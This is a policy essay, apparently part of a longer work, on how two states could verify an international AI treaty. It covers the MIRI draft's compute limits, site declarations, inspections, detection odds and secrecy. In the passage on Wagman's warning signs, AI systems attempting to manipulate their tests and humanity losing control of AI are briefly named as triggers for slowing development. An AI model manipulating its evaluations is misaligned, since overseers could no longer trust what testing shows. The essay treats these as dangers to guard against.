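A more precise definition of danger would not help much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test a model for that. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that any unauthorised work beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors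 then have to establish only whether a developer exceeded the limits, not what the developer intended.

### Rewriting one clause

State A and State B could replace their clause with four duties. The 120-day and 90-day deadlines come from the MIRI draft, and the other figures are invented.

| Duty | Draft wording | What State B could check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | "Each party shall list every site with more than 1,000 H100-class chips within 120 days, and update the list every 90 days." | Listed sites by inspection. Unlisted ones by satellite above about 10,000 chips, and by tracking chips below that |
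| Compute limit | "No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP." | The number of chips, their records, and reruns of selected parts |
| Notice of runs | "Each party shall give 30 days' notice of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, stating the site, start date and planned compute." | Whether activity at the site matches the notices |
| Evaluator access | "Evaluators whom both parties accept shall test each declared model before its developer uses it, and report whether the developer followed its safety plan." | Whether the evaluators got in and what they reported |

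Sites are listed by how many chips they have, regardless of how dangerous they are, so a weather centre with 1,100 chips is listed while a weapons laboratory with 900 is not. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would cover both. But Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

The compute limit addresses danger only indirectly, by using training compute as a proxy. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The limit therefore stops some harmless large models and allows some dangerous small ones. It also drops the original clause's words "without adequate safeguards", which allowed State A to build a powerful model if it took enough care. The limit applies to careful and careless developers alike.

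If a treaty requires notice, State A breaks it by failing to declare a training run, whatever the model is for. But the requirement doesn't restrict the projects themselves, so State A can announce a reckless one on time and carry on. State B also learns something from each notice about how fast State A is working.

Requiring evaluator access brings both danger and safeguards back into the agreement, but in a weaker form. State A now has to follow a procedure, so it can comply by admitting evaluators and keeping to its own safety plan, even if its safeguards are inadequate.

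A general promise can still be useful as a statement of purpose. The MIRI draft keeps one in its first article, a promise not to permit work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If State A found a way to train a powerful model on very few chips, State B could at least complain under that promise.

NIPP (2026), an American institute that studies defence policy, rejects the whole approach. It considers "count-and-cap" verification a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. It argues that countries compete over the inputs to AI: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. NIPP is right that counting chips does not measure what a model can do, but all of these inputs except talent are physical things that inspectors can count. Its objection therefore weakens the claim that a compute limit makes AI safe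 more than the claim that another state could check the limit.

### A ban, a warning or a brake

The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP almost everywhere in the world. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Since many of these models are freely available, the draft would also prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

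In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a much smaller bargain, in which the United States and China declare every run above some threshold in advance and let each other monitor it. Neither has to stop, but the threat of surprise falls, and each side has less reason to assume the worst about the other.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree on warning signs and on which development steps should slow or pause when those signs appear. Wagman doubts that the U.S. and China will agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but thinks both fear losing control of their own systems. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly proposes early-warning thresholds that a model would reach before it gained abilities no model should ever have.

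| | MIRI draft | Daley | Wagman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No large training runs | Declare large runs and accept monitoring | Slow down when agreed signs appear |
| Most observable part | Large sites and chip production | Large sites and declared runs | Unusual growth in computing |
| Least observable part | A ban on some AI research | Undeclared runs spread over small sites | Changes inside companies |
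| What it gives up | Benefits of more capable AI | Any limit on what models can do | A fixed limit known in advance |

Wagman's signs indicate danger more directly than a FLOP count does. They include AI systems doing much more of the research on AI, attempts to manipulate tests, and sharp improvements in dangerous biological or cyber abilities. But outsiders could see few of them besides the growth in computing, so her plan probably needs both monitoring of the kind Daley describes and evaluators inside companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour thresholds, in their case for AI that automates AI research. They would encourage a company that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. This avoids a complete halt, but a rival would find it harder to check how a company divides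 its staff than whether a site has stopped operating.

All three proposals depend on what the leading state expects to gain from winning the race. Daley concedes that a state that expects a large and lasting advantage has no reason to warn its rival, and that verification cannot create a common interest. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would threaten whoever built it, so a race would have no winner.

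Invented figures show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to State A, losing it −100, a deal 0, and a loss of control over AI −1,000. If State A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it prefers a deal if it puts the risk of losing control above about 2 per cent. At 90 per cent, that threshold rises to about 7 per cent. If it thinks its chance of winning is below 50 per cent, it prefers the deal even if it sees no risk of losing control. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues, but a government that believes it can control its own systems will not accept that figure, and better inspection would not change its mind.

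### Revising the proxy on a schedule

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three to keep blocking models of the same ability.

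The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, by which time the limit could be 27 times too high. It therefore lets a technical body change the thresholds sooner, and the body's director can lower them overnight if delay would be dangerous. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could preserve an outdated limit by doing nothing.

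State A and State B could reverse that default. Their limit would fall by two-thirds every January unless both governments agreed to keep it. Neither could then block an update alone. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, so that the required computing only halved each year, the limit would be more than three times too strict by the third year. A lower limit is also harder to check, so the treaty should require states to declare smaller sites each time the limit falls. Otherwise, each cut would add to the cheating that State B cannot see.

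Some advances will arrive before January. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. The ban helps keep the proxy reliable, but other states would find it harder to check than any other part of the draft.

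### Pairing a hidden promise with a visible one

The MIRI draft links its research ban to training runs to make the ban easier to observe. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors read the code. An unlisted technique in the code is evidence that somebody did forbidden research. These inspections catch only researchers who bring their results to a declared site. Scher and colleagues calculate that a set of 16 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

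State A's promise to protect its model weights could also be paired with one that inspectors can check, such as a limit of a tenth of a gigabit per second on outgoing connections. Copying the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would then take about 22 hours instead of 80 seconds. An employee could still carry out the weights on a disk, so the treaty would need to keep the promise to protect them.

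For AI that a company uses only internally, an agreement could pair obligations that are hard to observe with a more visible reporting requirement. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, which would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those from internal use. Under a treaty, each government could confirm to the other that such a law was in force, but not that every company obeyed it.

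Pairing a visible duty with a hidden one can also give false assurance. State A may put its best people on the visible duty, then cite its good record there as proof that it keeps the hidden one. A correct list of data centres could falsely reassure State B, as Iraq's nuclear declarations falsely reassured inspectors before 1991.

The IAEA now compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news, trade data and tips from governments. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, this cross-checking is what makes the agency's system work. Suppose State A lists 100,000 chips and inspectors count 100,000, but suppliers' records, which State A did not write, show that it bought 120,000. Without those records, inspectors would miss the other 20,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145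 days. Inspectors can reduce false assurance further by stating in every report which obligations they could not examine.

### Steps that both sides can see

Wagman argues that restraint is rational for each government only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Each government risks less if both take small steps at the same time. North Korea took a larger risk when it froze its reactors first and waited years for new ones. State A and State B could exchange their lists of sites on the same day, then each admit inspectors to one site in the same week, then to five. If State A stopped after the first visit, State B would have opened only one site to inspectors.

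Incident reports would be an easy place to start. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York requires notification within about 72 hours, and Chinese rules also require rapid reporting. Washington and Beijing could exchange monthly totals, which would reveal little about any company.

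The same duties may burden states unequally. If State A has 100 large sites and State B has 20, a rule that opens every site exposes far more industry in State A than in State B. Giving each state the same number of inspections has the opposite effect, because ten visits would cover half of State B's sites and a tenth of State A's. Negotiators could instead give every site the same chance of a visit, although State A might then complain that it receives five times as many inspections.

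Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against bargaining of this kind, at least at first. It proposes starting with regular exchanges of information and research on testing models, with neither side making concessions in return for the other's action. Red lines and limits on release would come later, once the two governments had restored a minimum of trust. Acting without a promised return makes sense for research on testing, where a country that shares first loses little, but less sense for a compute limit, where a country that stops first may fall behind. Scher and colleagues also put exchanges of information before limits in their sketch of how governments might reach a full treaty.

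Reciprocity also affects who does the inspecting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, international institutions supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. Those institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. These figures record negotiators' choices and don't measure which arrangements worked best.

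For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that monitors computing continuously and sends inspectors mainly when something looks wrong. Hiring inspectors would be difficult because those at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The MIRI draft sets up an international technical body, but also lets the United States and China run their own checks and gives both countries everything the body learns.

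### Deciding in advance what counts as a breach

Washington and Moscow argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, partly because they disagreed about its purpose. An AI treaty could avoid some of these arguments by defining violations in terms of simple facts, such as an unlisted site, an undeclared run or a refusal to admit inspectors. Small lapses need a separate category. Otherwise, when one state files a form late, the other must either ignore it or accuse that state of breaking the treaty.

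Daley also wants the parties to agree in advance on the consequences of a violation. He suggests graduated ones, such as closer inspection or suspending the market access that each side has granted the other. Closer inspection places little burden on State B, so State A can believe the threat. Suspending market access also hurts State B's own companies, so Iklé's doubt that an injured government will accept losses to punish a violation applies here.

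The MIRI draft goes much further. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence against another state may sabotage or bomb that state's data centres, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think clear consequences deter better. But a nuclear-armed government seems very unlikely to accept an attack on its territory because it once signed such a promise.

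A more basic weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of its own sites. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors can make up to 20 such visits a year in each country, but the Executive Council has to approve every visit by consensus. The two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence about each other, on whistleblowers, and on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives no single country a veto over challenge inspections.

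Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unusual pattern of computing should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation. States have proved unwilling to request inspections of a country with a powerful protector. The trigger would have to be set carefully to limit false alarms. If State A has 300 monitored sites and each produces a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, inspectors would make 36 unnecessary visits a year, which exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 20. Asking the operator for records first would quickly resolve many of these alarms. The trigger also works only where sensors are already in place, so it would not cover a site that State A never declared.

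### Catching a violation in time

Detection has to come early enough for State B to respond. If each monthly check independently has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance of catching it within *n* months is 1 − 0.7^*n*.

| Months of checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 9 | 96% |

Whether this is good enough depends on breakout time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-class chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, long enough for nine monthly checks. A site with 32,000 chips would take 90 days, long enough for only three checks. If State B then needed a month to confirm its evidence and respond, only the first two checks would help, and the chance of catching the run in time would fall to 51 per cent.

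Better algorithms shorten breakout time too. If the computing needed for the same ability falls to a third within a year, the smaller site needs about 97 days instead of 290. With the same inspection schedule, the chance of catching the run drops from 96 to 66 per cent. State B could bring it back to 96 per cent by checking every ten days, or nine times in 90 days.

The calculation is too optimistic if the checks keep missing the same violations. Suppose half of all violations occur where inspectors never look, and each monthly check catches 60 per cent of the rest. The chance of detection is still 30 per cent in the first month, but it reaches only 47 per cent after three months and almost 50 per cent after six, and it can never rise above 50. More frequent visits to declared sites would not raise that limit, so State B would have to spend the money on finding hidden sites through chip records,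 satellites and informants.

Verifiers usually need to detect a prohibited AI training run before it ends, because a finished model is so easy to copy. Daley argues that a system that detects the run only afterwards provides information but no warning, so he wants chips to report on their use during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs. The MIRI draft's deadlines allow about six days from a complaint to an inspection, plus the time the council takes to decide. That is quick enough to inspect a 90-day run before it ends if somebody notices it in the first two months.

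Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of today's AI. Their draft instead keeps chips in declared sites, where other states can watch or disable them, and allows a cap on yearly chip production.

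The same calculation applies to a state that leaves openly, since North Korea needed only about two months to restart its reactor. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and obliges a departing state to give up its large groups of chips first, but a government that had decided to race would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such chips would make leaving much slower, but they would also let State B switch off State A's computers during an unrelated crisis.

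### Separating compliance from secrets

More frequent and more detailed checks also reveal more about the party being checked. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present. It says that China cannot accept outsiders having access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home.

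Even harmless-looking data can be sensitive. Suppose State A reports each week only whether every large site stayed within the rules and how many chips were working. Daley points out that a series of such reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. By combining the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and purchases, State B may be able to work out when the next model will be ready. State B can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so State A has to consider what they could reveal in the future as well as now.

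Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and State A should be able to verify what State B collected, kept and passed on. Before the treaty takes effect, experts would test how much information the system leaks when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other data. Daley admits that some leakage is unavoidable. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a complete system facing a hostile government.

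Reporting less often would protect State A's secrets better, but it would also slow detection. With a report every three months, State B would see a 90-day run only once. Daley expects such tensions to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads State A to restrict access, which leaves State B less certain. Opponents of the treaty in State B cite that uncertainty and demand more access, which makes State A more fearful. He suggests basing demands for more access on tests by a panel that both governments trust. The panel could show whether a method of cheating that opponents describe would work, though it could not decide how much risk a government should accept.

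The panel could start before there is a treaty. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban worked on it for two decades, partly before governments were ready to negotiate. Daley thinks AI requires much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. Krawec suggests starting with something easier, a public database of model releases, chip shipments, research papers and company statements, which independent researchers could build without any government's consent. She rates the feasibility of the database as high and that of compulsory hardware lists as low for now, because no international body exists that could demand them.

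Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also advises starting with a limited system, provided its rules allow inspectors to close the gaps quickly once governments want them closed. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors before they covered all nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, though undiscovered failures would not appear in that record.

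An AI agreement could grow in the same way. Scher and colleagues describe a version of their draft in which governments have ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips, and the following 30 days to declare those with more than 10,000. State B could check these sites with its own satellites while inspectors learned to find smaller ones. But Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual start could give a government more opportunity to hide chips before the stricter rules applied.
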